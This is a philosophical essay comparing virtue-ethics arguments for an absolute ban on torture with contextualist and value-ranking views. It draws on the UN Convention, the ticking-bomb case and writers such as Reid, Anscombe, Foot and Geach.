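# Virtue ethics and the absolute rejection of torture, compared with contextualist and value-ranking ethics

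## The question, the main terms and the ticking-bomb case

The ethics of torture is the part of moral philosophy concerned with whether torture is always wrong and, if so, why. Almost everyone in the debate agrees that torture is a very great evil, but they disagree about whether anything, such as rescuing many innocent people, could ever justify it. Some philosophers argue that nothing could, because nobody can torture another person without acting viciously. Their argument belongs to virtue ethics, the family of theories that explain right action and the good life through virtues and vices. Two rival approaches are contextualism, which holds that the moral standing of an act depends on its situation, and value-ranking ethics, in which the higher-ranked value prevails.

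### What counts as torture

Article 1 of the United Nations' *Convention against Torture* (1984), which entered into force in 1987, gives the standard legal definition. It defines torture as an act that intentionally inflicts severe physical or mental pain or suffering for a purpose such as getting information or a confession, punishment, intimidation, coercion or discrimination of any kind. A public official must inflict the pain, instigate it, or at least consent to it or acquiesce in it. The definition excludes pain that comes only from lawful punishment.

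Philosophers dispute most parts of this definition. The requirement that the torturer be an official is the easiest to drop, since a kidnapper who burns his captive to learn the code of a safe is surely torturing him. The severity requirement is harder to settle, because pain lies on a continuum and a definition has to set a threshold. Jeff McMahan (2008), in *Torture in Principle and in Practice*, points out that this is especially awkward for absolutists, who think torture is never permissible. Few people will agree with them if twisting someone's arm counts as torture, so absolutists have reason to set the threshold high. They must then explain why nothing could justify pain just above the threshold when something might justify pain just below it.

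Michael Davis, a philosopher who opposes torture, denies that inflicting extreme mental suffering on a helpless person is always torture. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Torture* that supports him, interrogators torture a man's friend in the next room to make the man talk. The man suffers terribly, but he would suffer just as much if the interrogators were only pretending, in which case they would be torturing nobody. A mock execution looks more like torture, because the victim fears for his own life.

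The same entry also treats the victim's helplessness as essential to torture. A police officer who drives back a crowd with an electric cattle prod is not torturing anyone, because he does not control the people he hurts, but using the prod on a person strapped to a chair would be torture. The entry also proposes that torturers generally aim to break the victim's will, since they can seldom get a confession or a secret without doing so. Victims who hold out to the end have still been tortured.

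For the moral question, torture can be defined simply as the intentional infliction of severe pain or suffering on a person in the torturer's power. Most of the recent literature is about interrogation, where the torturer wants information from a captive.

### The legal ban and the moral question

Under Article 2 of the United Nations convention, "no exceptional circumstances whatsoever" can justify torture, not even war, the threat of war or internal political instability. An order from a superior is no justification either. States must make torture a crime, and their courts may not admit statements obtained by torture, except as evidence against the accused torturer. A separate article requires states to prevent cruel or degrading treatment that falls short of torture. The clause about exceptional circumstances mentions only torture, so it can matter a good deal whether an act is classed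 as torture or as lesser ill-treatment.

This is a legal rule, and a person can support it without believing that torture is wrong in every possible case. Legislators write laws for situations that recur, to be applied by many officials over many years, so they cannot fit a law to each case as a person can fit a moral judgement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on torture gives the example of shipwrecked sailors who killed and ate a cabin boy to stay alive. A court convicted them of murder and the authorities later commuted the sentence, but nobody proposed changing the law of murder to allow for such cases. McMahan thinks torture could be morally permissible in principle, but that domestic and international law should prohibit it without exceptions. The American lawyer Alan Dershowitz also thought torture morally justifiable in some extreme emergencies, but he concluded that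 judges should be able to issue warrants for it.

So the convention does not settle the philosophical question of whether an act of torture could ever be the right thing to do, whatever the law ought to be.

### Three kinds of rule

An absolute prohibition is a rule against a kind of act that no circumstance or consequence can override. For example, a football league's ban on referees betting on matches they referee is absolute if it makes no exception for a tiny stake or a referee's desperate need for money. In ethics, absolutists accept that keeping such a rule may lead to disaster. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* traces this attitude to Immanuel Kant, who endorsed the saying "do justice though the world perish".

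A person can reject absolute prohibitions without being a relativist, because they can still believe in objective moral truths. They may think that whether a particular act is right depends on the circumstances but not on custom or opinion.

A for-the-most-part rule normally holds but has exceptions. For example, people should return what they have borrowed when the owner asks for it, but not the car keys when the owner is drunk. The rule is useful even though nobody could list all its exceptions in advance. The phrase goes back to Aristotle, who warns in the first book of the *Nicomachean Ethics* that ethics deals in things that are "only for the most part true". He adds that an educated person looks for as much precision as the subject allows. In the second book, however, he mentions actions whose names imply that they are bad, such as theft and murder. Philosophers who want exceptionless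 rules and philosophers who distrust them can therefore both cite him.

A threshold rule holds even when breaking it would do more good, until the harm of keeping it passes some high level. Most people would not break down a neighbour's door to stop a dripping tap, even if the damp would cost the neighbour more than a new door, but they would if the house were on fire with a child inside. Philosophers call the view that moral duties work like this threshold deontology, deontology being the ethics of duties. Larry Alexander's *Deontology at the Threshold* (2000) describes the view with torture as one of its examples. One may not torture an innocent person to save two or three others, but at some larger number torture becomes permissible or even mandatory.

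Only a sufficiently great harm can override a threshold rule, whereas a for-the-most-part rule may have exceptions of any sort, including quite small ones.

### Absolute in principle and absolute in practice

A prohibition is absolute in principle if it has no exception in any conceivable case. It is absolute in practice if it has no exception in any case people actually face. Much of the disagreement about torture arises because some writers mean the first and others mean the second.

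Davis holds the practical version. In a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, he says that torture is absolutely wrong "for moral agents like us". He claims that nothing in the real world has ever outweighed the evil of torture or ever will, but he does not extend this claim to every imaginable case. Ian Fishback, in *The Absolute In-Practice Human Right Against Torture*, also argues against ever allowing torture in practice.

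Different evidence counts against the two claims. One coherent imaginary case in which torture would be right is enough to refute the claim that torture is absolutely wrong in principle. It does not refute the practical claim, because a defender can accept that torture would be right in that case and deny that anything like it will happen. Two defenders of the practical claim might even disagree about whether saving ten lives is enough to justify torture, while both expect that no real interrogator will ever face the choice. Their shared claim is partly about what happens in the world, so facts can count for or against it.

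A threshold rule can also be absolute in practice. If the threshold is so high that no real case reaches it, the rule forbids torture in every real case, just as an absolute prohibition does.

### Virtue ethics

Virtue ethics goes back to Plato and Aristotle in the West and to Confucius and Mencius in the East. It returned to English-speaking philosophy after 1958, when Elizabeth Anscombe published an influential attack on the moral theories of her day. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Virtue Ethics* (2003), almost every modern version relies on three Greek ideas: virtue, practical wisdom and flourishing.

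A virtue is an excellent, deeply rooted trait of character, such as honesty or courage. A vice is a bad trait, such as cruelty or cowardice. Virtue takes more than good behaviour, so a trader who never cheats because he is afraid of being caught is not yet honest. An honest person takes the fact that a statement would be a lie as a strong reason not to make it, likes to have honest friends, and is not amused by stories of clever fraud. That reason is strong "though perhaps not overriding", in the entry's words, and the case for rejecting torture absolutely depends largely on whether the same is true of the reason against being cruel.

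Practical wisdom, in Greek *phronesis*, is the developed ability to see what should be done in a situation and to do it. Well-meaning adolescents often lack it. They make things worse when they try to help, because they do not foresee the effects or because they give a minor point as much weight as the main one. People with practical wisdom know from experience which features of a situation matter, and sometimes they see that only one does. Aristotle defined virtue as a state of character that lies in a mean between two vices, where the mean is what a person of practical wisdom would determine it to be.

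Flourishing is one translation of *eudaimonia*, and happiness is another. It means living well as a human being, and people can be wrong about whether they are flourishing, much as they can be wrong about whether they are healthy. Most virtue ethicists think flourishing requires virtue. Aristotle thought it also requires some good luck, while Plato and the Stoics thought virtue was enough.

Virtue ethics also yields rules of conduct, such as doing what is honest or charitable and avoiding what is dishonest, callous or brutal. Virtue ethicists disagree about what makes an act wrong. Michael Slote judges an act by the person's actual motives. Linda Zagzebski asks whether a person with practical wisdom would characteristically do it, and whether they would feel guilty afterwards. Christine Swanton considers several accounts, the most permissive of which counts an act as right if it is not vicious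 overall. A defender of torture could appeal to the word "overall", because an act may be harsh in one respect and compassionate in another.

Virtue ethics differs most clearly from the other two main traditions in the questions its adherents would ask an interrogator. Consequentialists judge acts by their results, so they would ask how much suffering the torture will cause and how much it will prevent. Deontologists, who start from duties and rights, would ask whether he has a duty not to torture that still binds him here. Deontologists disagree about the answer. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* (2011) notes that some regard such constraints as absolute and others would override them to avoid catastrophe. Virtue ethicists would ask whether the act is cruel or unjust, and what a good person would do in the interrogator's place. Adherents of each tradition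 also consider what the others care about. For example, a virtuous person thinks about consequences, since it would be reckless not to.

### Contextualism and value ranking

This report uses "contextualism" broadly, for views on which an act's moral standing, or the truth of a moral claim, depends on context. The best-known form is particularism, which Jonathan Dancy defends. Particularists deny that moral judgement depends on general principles, because a feature that counts against one act may not count against another.

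Value ranking means ordering values or duties and settling conflicts in favour of the higher or weightier one. W. D. Ross, for instance, described "prima facie" duties, which bind a person unless a weightier duty overrides them. The duty to help an injured stranger by the road overrides a promise to meet a friend for lunch.

### The ticking-bomb case

Nearly every writer on the ethics of torture discusses an imagined case in which torture is the only way to save many lives. Jeremy Bentham, the founder of utilitarianism, described an early version in 1804, in which a captured criminal could reveal where others were tormenting a hundred innocent people. Jean Lartéguy's novel *Les Centurions* (1960), set during the Algerian War, popularized the version with bombs.

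The philosopher Fritz Allhoff (2005), in *A Defense of Torture*, sets out an especially strict version. A terrorist has put a bomb in a public place, and many people will die if it explodes. The police have just caught a terrorist, and they are certain of all the following:

1. The captive is responsible for the bomb.
2. He knows the details that could lead to its defusing.
3. Without his confession there is no other way to defuse it.
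4. If he gives the information, the police will certainly defuse the bomb.
5. He will not give the information unless they torture him.
6. If they torture him, he will give the true details and nothing else, so no false lead will waste their time.

Allhoff then asks whether torture is permissible, impermissible or obligatory, and answers that it is at least permissible. He presents the six conditions as jointly sufficient, meaning that torture is permissible when all of them hold, but not as necessary. The case alone therefore does not establish what the police may do when one of the conditions fails. If a critic points to further bad effects, such as harm to the interrogator or a rise in terrorism, Allhoff replies that the case can be adjusted to remove or outweigh them.

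Other versions assume less certainty. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on torture, a small nuclear device is about to explode in London and there is no time to evacuate the city. The police know that their captive leads the group behind the attack, but there is only "a reasonable chance" that he will talk under torture, and if he does, they can probably disarm the device. Allhoff makes both outcomes certain. His six conditions specify what the captive has done, what he knows and how the torture will turn out, but not the interrogator's motives or character.

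## From vice to a rule without exceptions

Virtue ethicists mostly write about what good people are like, whereas a ban on torture applies to a kind of act, whoever commits it. To derive such a ban from character, a virtue ethicist has to show that there are some acts a good person would never do. Several ancient philosophers thought that such acts exist.

### Forbidden acts in Aristotle and Cicero

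Aristotle saw virtue as a mean, so he thought people could usually go wrong in two directions, for example by getting too angry or not angry enough. In Book 2 of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, however, he says that some emotions and actions have no right amount. His examples are the emotions of spite, shamelessness and envy, and the actions of adultery, theft and murder. On this view, adultery is wrong however rarely someone commits it and whoever they commit it with.

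Aristotle says these things have names that "already imply badness". He may mean that the names refer to deeds that are bad in themselves, but people seem to use some of these names only after judging a deed to be bad. Someone who thinks a killing is justified will not call it murder, so telling him never to murder will not stop him.

Plato gives a longer list in the *Republic*. His just person never embezzles money, robs temples, breaks oaths, or betrays friends or country. Plato thinks such acts upset the harmony of the soul. Jeremy Reid (2019), in *Virtue, Rule-Following, and Absolute Prohibitions*, points out that on Plato's view the acts upset the soul because they are unjust. So a philosopher who says that torture makes people cruel still has to explain what is cruel about torture.

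The Roman statesman Cicero went furthest, writing in *On Duties* that a wise man would not commit certain repulsive or wicked acts "even to save his country". Cicero thought saving one's country was among the most important things a person could do, so he held that some acts stay forbidden even when the stakes are about as high as they can be. He adds that the country would not consent to such acts on its behalf. If torture were one of them, then by his reasoning the people threatened by a ticking bomb would refuse to be saved by it, though it is doubtful that most real people would. Cicero does not describe the acts in the passage, but he says that the Stoic philosopher Posidonius collected many of them and that some are too shocking to mention.

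### Anscombe's demand and Foot's remark

The modern version of the idea comes from Anscombe's *Modern Moral Philosophy* (1958). She argued that the phrase "morally wrong" made sense when people believed in a divine lawgiver, but that they kept using it after losing that belief. She compared this to calling things "criminal" after criminal law and courts had been abolished and forgotten. She recommended naming the particular fault instead, such as "untruthful" or "unjust". We would then ask whether an act was unjust, and sometimes the answer would be clear at once.

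Anscombe distinguished between acts that are unjust given the circumstances and acts that are intrinsically unjust. Taking a man's machine and destroying it is normally unjust, but it may not be if you need to do it to divert a flood. Having a court punish a man for something he clearly did not do, however, is unjust whatever the circumstances and whatever good may come of it. New facts could change this verdict only by changing the description of the act, for example if the judges honestly believed him guilty. Philosophers of her day were willing to discuss whether such a punishment might sometimes be "morally right", but Anscombe replied that nobody could argue that it would ever be just.

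Frey (2020) argues that the need for absolute prohibitions unites the main claims of Anscombe's paper. Anscombe's examples of acts that Jewish and Christian ethics forbids whatever the consequences include killing the innocent, punishing one person for another's crime, and treachery, but not torture.

Teichmann (2018), in *Are There Any Intrinsically Unjust Acts?*, explains that Anscombe's just person has a standing intention to refuse unjust acts and does not consider certain kinds of act as options when deliberating. She may still do such an act. A starving prisoner may snatch another prisoner's bread and still be a just person, who will probably regret it afterwards. An interrogator who tortures after losing control and one who calmly decides that torture is the best option have both broken the rule, but only the second has treated torture as an option to be weighed. Teichmann tentatively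 accepts that some acts are intrinsically unjust. He also thinks, unlike Anscombe, that a just person may sometimes face a dilemma with no way out.

Philippa Foot, who taught at Oxford alongside Anscombe, applied the idea to torture. In a remark from *Natural Goodness* (2001) that Reid quotes, she says that any act of torture is "in my firm opinion morally 'out'", whatever the circumstances. She calls the description "torture" "frequently unchallengeable", which leaves room for reasonable dispute about whether some acts are torture.

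Foot gives this as her opinion in a few lines of a discussion of John Stuart Mill, and she may not have based it on virtue alone. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philippa Foot* (2018), she explicitly disavowed virtue ethics and thought morality consisted partly of rights and duties that could not simply be derived from the virtues. Her objection to torture may therefore depend on the captive's rights as much as on the torturer's cruelty.

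### Reid's three sources of absolute rules

The philosopher Candace Vogler has said it is surprising that virtue ethicists inspired by Anscombe wrote so little about prohibitions. Reid tries to fill this gap by describing three ways virtue ethics can produce rules without exceptions.

The main one is that some acts directly manifest vice, or cannot be done virtuously. Reid's examples include rape, genocide and the abuse of children, but also bullying, plagiarism, jumping a queue and singing along at the opera. He does not think any one feature makes all of these wrong. Singing along is inconsiderate because people have paid to hear the performers, and that does not explain why rape is wrong.

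Absolute rules can also come from a person's role. Patients do not want their doctor to wonder whether their organs would do more good in someone else, and a chef may not spit in the soup. Reid gives three reasons for treating such rules as binding even when breaking one seems likely to do good. Institutions depend on trust, people inside a large institution often know too little to judge when an exception would be safe, and a good person can put things right later without leaving the role. For example, a lawyer who gets a guilty client acquitted through a loophole can then press for a change in the law. Reid extends the point to the commitments around which people build their lives. Cicero thought it reasonable for others to accept Caesar's mercy, but also reasonable for Cato the Younger, who had spent his life defending the Roman Republic, to kill himself rather than accept it.

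The remaining source is the guidance of the wise. Religious ethics can appeal to the commands of a perfectly good and all-knowing God. Secular virtue ethics has no such authority, but it can appeal to people of practical wisdom, who may have learned from long experience that certain acts are never virtuous, even when they look as if they might be. Reid thinks we should listen to them because they understand virtue and vice better than we do.

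Roles and the advice of wise people can both support a ban on torture, but neither is enough to establish a universal one. A rule of the police or the medical profession would not bind a private citizen who happened to catch the bomber. Reid also admits that most sophisticated institutions allow for cases their general rules do not fit, and that some roles, such as guarding a concentration camp, are incompatible with virtue. Wise people presumably have a reason for telling us never to torture, and a philosopher wants to know that reason. The case for a universal ban therefore depends on showing that torture always manifests vice.

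### Corrupt means, corrupt ends and the test

Reid thinks virtuous actions have good ends and are sensible ways of achieving them. An act can therefore be corrupt because it is a reliably bad means, like jumping the queue at an airport, which is unfair to the other passengers and does not make the plane leave any sooner. It can also be corrupt because it requires an end that no virtuous person would have. Reid puts torture in this second category because it "necessarily involves intending intense pain and distress".

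Reid also offers a test. An act directly manifests vice if we are justified in condemning it without asking why the person did it. If a man confesses to abusing children, nobody waits to hear whether it was part of a plan for some greater good. If he was hallucinating or under hypnosis, that would affect our judgment of his character, but it would not make the act any better.

Reid treats killing differently. He imagines us hearing that forty people were killed in a village in Iraq. We would be upset, but before condemning anyone we would want to know whether the deaths were avoidable, whether someone was reckless, or whether the killings were part of a strategy to minimize civilian casualties. Reid concludes that killing does not directly manifest vice, although genocide does. Killing is often vicious but sometimes required, so consequences can help justify it. He thinks consequences cannot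 help justify the acts we can condemn at once, including torture.

Many people would condemn a torturer before hearing his reasons, but part of the contrast with killing comes from the choice of words. "Killing" covers accidents, self-defence and war, while "torture" implies severe, deliberate pain and a helpless victim. The broad word comparable to "killing" is "hurting", and if we hear that someone hurt a man badly, we do ask why. Most of us condemn the deliberate killing of a prisoner tied to a chair as quickly as we condemn torture.

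Condemning an act before hearing the reason for it is also different from knowing that no reason could justify it. If you hear that a father locked his small daughter out of the house on a winter night, you may be right to condemn him, and right to take it back when you learn that the house was full of gas. The test shows that we may assume the worst about torture when we know nothing else. In the ticking-bomb case we know why the interrogator tortures, and people who have heard his reason disagree about whether it justifies the torture.

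### The argument step by step

The test is only meant to help us recognize vicious acts. Reid's argument for putting torture among them does not depend on it, and can be set out like this:

1. Anyone who tortures a person intends that person to suffer severely.
2. Anyone who intends another person to suffer severely acts viciously, whatever the further purpose.
3. So anyone who tortures a person acts viciously.
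4. Nobody should ever act viciously, whatever depends on it.
5. So nobody should ever torture anyone.

Step 3 follows from premises 1 and 2, and the conclusion follows from step 3 and premise 4. Anyone who rejects the conclusion therefore has to reject premise 1, 2 or 4.

### Is the pain an end or a means?

Premise 1 looks true by definition, since torture is the intentional infliction of severe pain or suffering. It might still seem unfair to the interrogator in the ticking-bomb case. Unlike a sadist, who wants the pain for its own sake, the interrogator wants to know where the bomb is and would be glad to find out without hurting anybody.

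But people intend their means as well as their ends. A burglar who smashes a window to get into a house intends to smash it, even if he would have preferred an open door. Foot relied on the same point when she defended the doctrine of double effect, which allows people to cause some harms as a side effect that they may not aim at. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains her version with two medical cases. A doctor who has only enough of a drug to save either one patient or five others may give it to the five, although the one will die. But the doctor may not withhold a life-saving drug from one patient in order to use his organs for five people after he dies. In the organ case, the plan depends on the patient's death, so the doctor is aiming at it. The interrogator's plan depends on the captive's pain in the same way, because he would have to find a method that hurt if the captive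 felt nothing.

So premise 1 survives, but torture for information does not fit neatly into either of Reid's two kinds of corruption. The interrogator's final end, saving lives, is good, and torture is not a useless means in Allhoff's version of the case, where it is certain to work. Reid can still say that the pain is the interrogator's immediate end and that this is enough to corrupt the act. But that amounts to premise 2, that it is vicious to aim at severe pain even when doing so will achieve something good.

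### Surgery, self-defence and the helpless captive

Neither surgery before anaesthetics nor killing in self-defence is a counterexample to premise 2. The surgeon expected the patient to be in agony but did not intend it, and the operation would have gone better without the pain. The defender wants to stop the attacker and does not need him to suffer.

Other cases are more awkward. A dentist taps one tooth after another to find the one that hurts, so she is using pain as a means, although it is brief and the patient has agreed to it. A woman who uses pepper spray on an attacker intends him severe pain, without his agreement and not for his own good, because the pain is part of what stops him. Hardly anyone would call her vicious. Premise 2 is therefore too broad as it stands, and it needs to be narrowed to something like this:

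2a. Anyone who intends severe suffering for a person in their power, against that person's will and not for that person's own good, acts viciously.

This excludes the dentist, the surgeon and the woman with the pepper spray and still covers the interrogator. A critic may complain that it was drawn up to fit only torture, but there is a reason to give helplessness such weight. The attacker can end the pain by stopping his attack, and the woman then has no reason to go on. The captive is no longer attacking anybody, and the interrogator uses his pain to make him act against his will. A defender of torture will answer that the captive can also end the pain, by talking, and that his bomb remains a threat while he stays silent. The two sides disagree about whether the captive is a defeated enemy or is still attacking.

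They also disagree about what makes an act cruel. If cruelty is a matter of enjoying other people's suffering or not caring about it, a reluctant interrogator who hates what he is doing and stops as soon as he can may not be cruel at all. That makes cruelty depend too much on feelings. An official who feels nothing while he orders a flogging is cruel in a familiar way, and so is one who feels sorry but orders it anyway because it is useful. Reid's view has the advantage of focusing on what the torturer is trying to bring about. However unhappy the interrogator is, he has to watch for signs of agony and treat them as progress. I think that is cruel in at least one respect.

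 Some virtue ethicists accept this and still think that compassion for the bomb's victims can make the act right on the whole.

### Does the word "torture" already contain the verdict?

If "murder" means wrongful killing, then "murder is always wrong" is true but trivial, and even philosophers who reject all moral principles can accept it. Väyrynen uses this example in *Moral Generalism and Moral Particularism* to explain why a genuine moral principle has to be substantive.

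"Torture" does not seem to work like this. Its definition includes pain, intention and power over the victim, none of which is a moral verdict. When Allhoff says that torture is sometimes permissible, people may think he is mistaken, but they do not think he has misunderstood the word. The claim that torture is always wrong is therefore more than a matter of definition.

The word "cruel" causes more trouble. If it means inflicting suffering without adequate justification, nobody can know that the interrogator is cruel until they know whether he is justified, so premise 2a assumes what the argument is supposed to prove. If "cruel" just describes deliberately making a helpless person suffer, premise 2a is easy to accept, but someone can grant that the interrogator is being cruel and still ask whether he ought to be cruel just this once.

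Anscombe discussed the same difficulty with "unjust". She accepted that people can ask whether they might ever need to commit an injustice, and described several answers. A follower of Plato or Aristotle would say that people need the virtues to flourish, so injustice damages what matters most in a life. Someone else would say that we need a certain result and can get it only by acting unjustly. She clearly thought the second answer was a disgrace, but admitted "a huge gap" in the philosophical case for the first, because nobody had a good enough account of human nature, action, virtue or flourishing.

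### Why should nobody ever act viciously?

Loveless (2018), in *Principled Virtue*, offers two arguments that would support premise 4. He claims that every virtue comes with a negative principle. If justice is a virtue, any unjust act is wrong, and if kindness is a virtue, any rude act is wrong. On his view, an act is right if it conflicts with no virtue.

Loveless's first argument starts from the idea that virtue explains right and wrong. Virtues make people good and vices make them bad, and people acquire both by acting in the corresponding ways. He infers that acts of vice are themselves bad. Because a person can go wrong by failing in any one of the several virtues, an act is wrong if it conflicts with even one. If injustice merely counted against an act, he argues, a person could act rightly while doing something that tends to corrupt him, which makes little sense if being virtuous matters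 most.

The weak point is inferring that an act is wrong from how it tends to affect the person who does it. Fighting in a just war may harden a soldier without being wrong. Loveless could reply that the soldier's acts are not vicious, however much they harden him, but that reply requires some test of viciousness other than an act's effect on character.

Loveless's other argument is about how people become virtuous. Children who learn to be just learn to refuse unfair acts because they are unfair, without first checking whether unfairness would be useful. A just teacher, however tired, does not consider throwing a pile of essays in the air and grading them by where they land. Loveless concludes that having a virtue partly means having made up one's mind in advance. This seems right as a description of good people, but it does not show that they are never mistaken, because a habit that is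 right in every ordinary case could still be wrong in a very unusual one.

Loveless also considers the objection that his principles are trivial. He replies that we can recognize the punishment of an innocent person as unjust without first deciding that it is wrong, and that hardly anyone believes rudeness is always wrong. On his view, being rude to a guard would be wrong even if it were the only way to save a city, unless it did not count as real rudeness in such a case. But if his defenders allow that exception, a defender of torture can likewise argue that torturing someone to save a city is not real cruelty.

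Loveless's principles forbid acts under the names of vices, such as cruelty, so he would need a further argument to show that torture is always cruel. Reid instead prohibits the act-type itself. He also allows many rules that hold only for the most part, so he does not have to say that every small unkindness is forbidden whatever the stakes. Premise 2a is closer to Reid's work and premise 4 to Loveless's, and a complete argument needs both. Neither fully answers Peter Geach's objection that a good person might sacrifice some of his own virtue to prevent a disaster.

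### A ban in principle or only in practice?

If all the premises are true, the argument establishes a ban in principle, because torture would involve aiming at a helpless person's agony in any possible world, including one where it always worked. *Because It Is Wrong*, a book about torture, defends such a ban. The essay *Heaven*, which restates the book's thesis, holds that torture would be wrong even if it averted a disaster and had no bad consequences.

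Reid claims less than this. He says that acts such as rape are impermissible "not by logical necessity but by facts about how our world works". In our experience rape never prevents genocide, and he thinks ethics should be about our world and not about "some grotesque possible world" in which it does. By itself, this argument supports only a ban in practice. Väyrynen notes that philosophers usually regard fundamental moral principles as necessary, or true in every possible world. A rule that depends on how our world works is not fundamental in that sense, though it may still be perfectly reliable in our world.

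Reid gives two reasons together, that rape involves intending evils and that no good would come of it. Applied to torture, the first would hold in Allhoff's imaginary case, but the second would not, because Allhoff stipulates that the torture succeeds. Reid also says that a virtuous person can refuse to torture a captive to find a bomb simply because torture is "itself cruel and vicious". That sounds like a ban in principle, whereas his general statement about how the world works sounds like a practical one. The best way to reconcile them is to read Reid as committed to the practical ban, and to treat the argument from intention as a possible route to a stronger one.

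Reid's account of people who are not perfectly virtuous also supports the practical ban. Drawing on Martha Nussbaum, he says that people should stick to a generally sound rule when they are short of time, lack information, have an imperfect character, or may be biased. An interrogator trying to find a ticking bomb is likely to meet all four conditions. Reid adds that people rarely do evil for its own sake and usually tell themselves that it is necessary for some good purpose. An interrogator who feels sure that he has found an exception to the rule therefore has a reason to distrust himself.

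These are good reasons for a real interrogator to obey the rule, but they would not apply to someone who knew everything stipulated in Allhoff's case. They also make the practical ban depend on evidence. If torture once saved many lives that nothing else could have saved, the claim that no good ever comes of it would be false, and only the argument from intention could show that the torturer should have refused.

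## Refusing when the cost is high

A virtuous interrogator will very much want to save the people near the bomb. Virtue ethicists often imagine that a virtuous person in such a position would kill one person to save five and feel guilty afterwards. In *Virtue, Rule-Following, and Absolute Prohibitions*, Reid objects that this makes virtuous people "consequentialists with feelings". He thinks virtuous people care about consequences but do not let consequences settle what to do. He therefore has to explain how someone can care about the bomb's victims and still refuse to torture the captive.

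### Reasons that do not count

One explanation comes from John McDowell, who thinks of virtue as an ability to see what a situation requires. He thinks that when virtuous people see what they must do, this can silence opposing considerations rather than outweigh them, so that they no longer count as reasons at all. Reid gives the example of a hungry shopper who is tempted to eat a cake before paying for it. If she weighs her hunger against the wrongness of stealing and narrowly decides to wait, she has behaved properly but is not yet fully honest. A fully honest shopper may be just as hungry, but she does not see her hunger as a reason to steal.

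The difference between outweighing a reason and silencing it matters for an absolute prohibition, because a strong enough opposing reason can always outweigh one that is merely strong. A silenced reason has no weight, so a more delicious cake makes no difference to the honest shopper.

But as Reid points out, silencing does not help much when both sides appeal to virtue. Concern for the victims of a bomb comes from compassion and justice, and nobody with those virtues could ignore hundreds of deaths the way an honest person ignores the appeal of a cake.

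A defender of McDowell could make the narrower claim that the victims' need counts in favour of some ways of helping them, but not in favour of torture. If five patients need organs, their doctor has a strong reason to telephone other hospitals but no reason to kill the man in the next bed. Likewise, an interrogator who cares about the victims may have every reason to search the city and none to torture. This is a coherent account of how an absolutist thinks, though it does not show that she is right. McDowell also doubts that general rules can capture what virtuous people see, so a consideration that they disregard in one case might count in another. Silencing can therefore explain a particular refusal, but it cannot by itself produce a rule without exceptions.

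### Other options, hope and responsibility

Someone who has ruled out torture has to look for alternatives. Reid thinks it is a moral failing to accept too quickly that there are only two options. Anscombe discussed a government that must execute an innocent man or face a nuclear war, and suggested that it might pretend to comply and arrange for the man to "escape". An interrogator might convince the captive that his accomplices have already talked, or bring in a relative to plead with him. Reid argues that virtuous people search hard for alternatives because they take the rule seriously. This is plausible, since people who know they may torture as a last resort have less reason to try everything else. But he claims only that there is often another way.

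Sabina Lovibond, in *Absolute Prohibitions without Divine Promises* (2004), considers how people could keep absolute prohibitions without relying on God to make things turn out well. Part of her answer is hope, which Reid applies to torture. If the interrogator tortures the captive, he will certainly suffer, but he may not tell her anything reliable, and the bomb may not go off even if he does not. She can therefore hope that the dilemma is only apparent, and answer the terrorist's threat with "We shall see". She does not deceive herself about the odds, and Reid thinks people need hope most when the odds are poor.

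Harm that is certain differs from benefit that is uncertain, but the difference does not always count against acting. Surgeons, for example, cut people open for operations that may fail. Like someone who refuses to torture, an interrogator who decides to torture can hope for a good outcome, such as the captive talking quickly. The refuser's hope does not change the odds. It may keep her from despairing or giving in too early, but it does not make refusal the right choice when the bomb will very probably explode.

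If the bomb does explode, Reid says, a virtuous person might rather take responsibility for letting that happen than have done something vicious. By taking responsibility, he means accepting the blame, working to repair the harm, and trying to prevent such situations from arising again.

Reid asks more of her than Anscombe does. Anscombe held that people are not responsible for the bad consequences of their good actions, and get no credit for the good consequences of their bad ones. She imagined a man with a child to support who will be jailed unless he does something disgraceful. Going to jail would stop him supporting the child, but Anscombe thought this quite different from deserting the child on purpose. If we treated the two alike, he would have to weigh desertion against the disgraceful act, and might well decide that the disgraceful act was the lesser evil.

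Reid's refuser does not intend the deaths either, but she treats them as her concern, which seems more humane. She still cannot make up for hundreds of deaths. An interrogator who tortured could also take responsibility, by confessing and accepting punishment. Taking responsibility would reflect well on either of them, but it would not show which had made the right choice.

### Anscombe's "corrupt mind"

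Anscombe thought something had already gone wrong with people who were prepared to consider the forbidden option. She wrote of anyone who thinks in advance that executing an innocent man might be an open question: "I do not want to argue with him; he shows a corrupt mind". The words "in advance" matter because she regarded someone who has the thought in an actual emergency as a normally tempted human being. Her charge therefore applies more to philosophers, and perhaps to officials drawing up a policy, than to a frightened interrogator.

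The philosopher Brad Hooker complained that Anscombe's remark begs the question. Lovibond replies in *Absolute Prohibitions without Divine Promises* that Anscombe was openly declining to argue. That is a fair defence, but it also means the remark gives her opponents no reason to change their minds.

Reid considers someone who says that justice requires executing an innocent man, because it would be unjust to let millions of people be murdered. But knowingly executing an innocent man is plainly unjust, so justice would both require and forbid the same act. To avoid this contradiction, the speaker could say that such executions are normally unjust but that this one is not. Reid thinks this answer is corrupt, because the speaker has changed his idea of justice until it approves of murdering an innocent man. Similarly, someone who says that kindness requires torture must think either that kindness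 can require cruelty or that this torture is not cruel.

Reid's argument works against people who say that a vicious act has become virtuous, but not against people who admit that torture is unjust and still think it necessary. They may think that compassion for the victims calls for torture while justice to the captive forbids it, in which case two virtues conflict but neither contradicts itself. Such conflicts are not illogical. In *Torture and Moral Integrity*, Matthew Kramer (2014) argues that a person can have both a duty to do something and a duty not to do it, although nobody could fulfil both.

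### Geach's objection

Peter Geach believed in absolute prohibitions but doubted that an ethics of virtue could support them without God. In *The Moral Law and the Law of God* (1969), he agrees with Foot that people need the virtues. He also agrees that deciding to be brave only when it is not too dangerous is deciding not to be brave at all. A virtuous person therefore cannot be ready in advance to do evil, and if he does it he may wreck his character. But Geach imagines someone asking this person, "Are you the only person to be considered?" If keeping his integrity would lead to a terrible disaster, the questioner asks, has he not got "a hand to burn for your country"?

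This objection is powerful because it appeals to virtue itself. Good people give up money, health and sometimes their lives for others. We admire a firefighter for going into a burning building when she may come out scarred and traumatized. If torturing the captive would damage the interrogator's character, her character looks like one more thing that a generous person would sacrifice. Someone who would die for strangers but would not become a worse person to save them seems to value her own goodness above the lives of the strangers, who die because she refuses.

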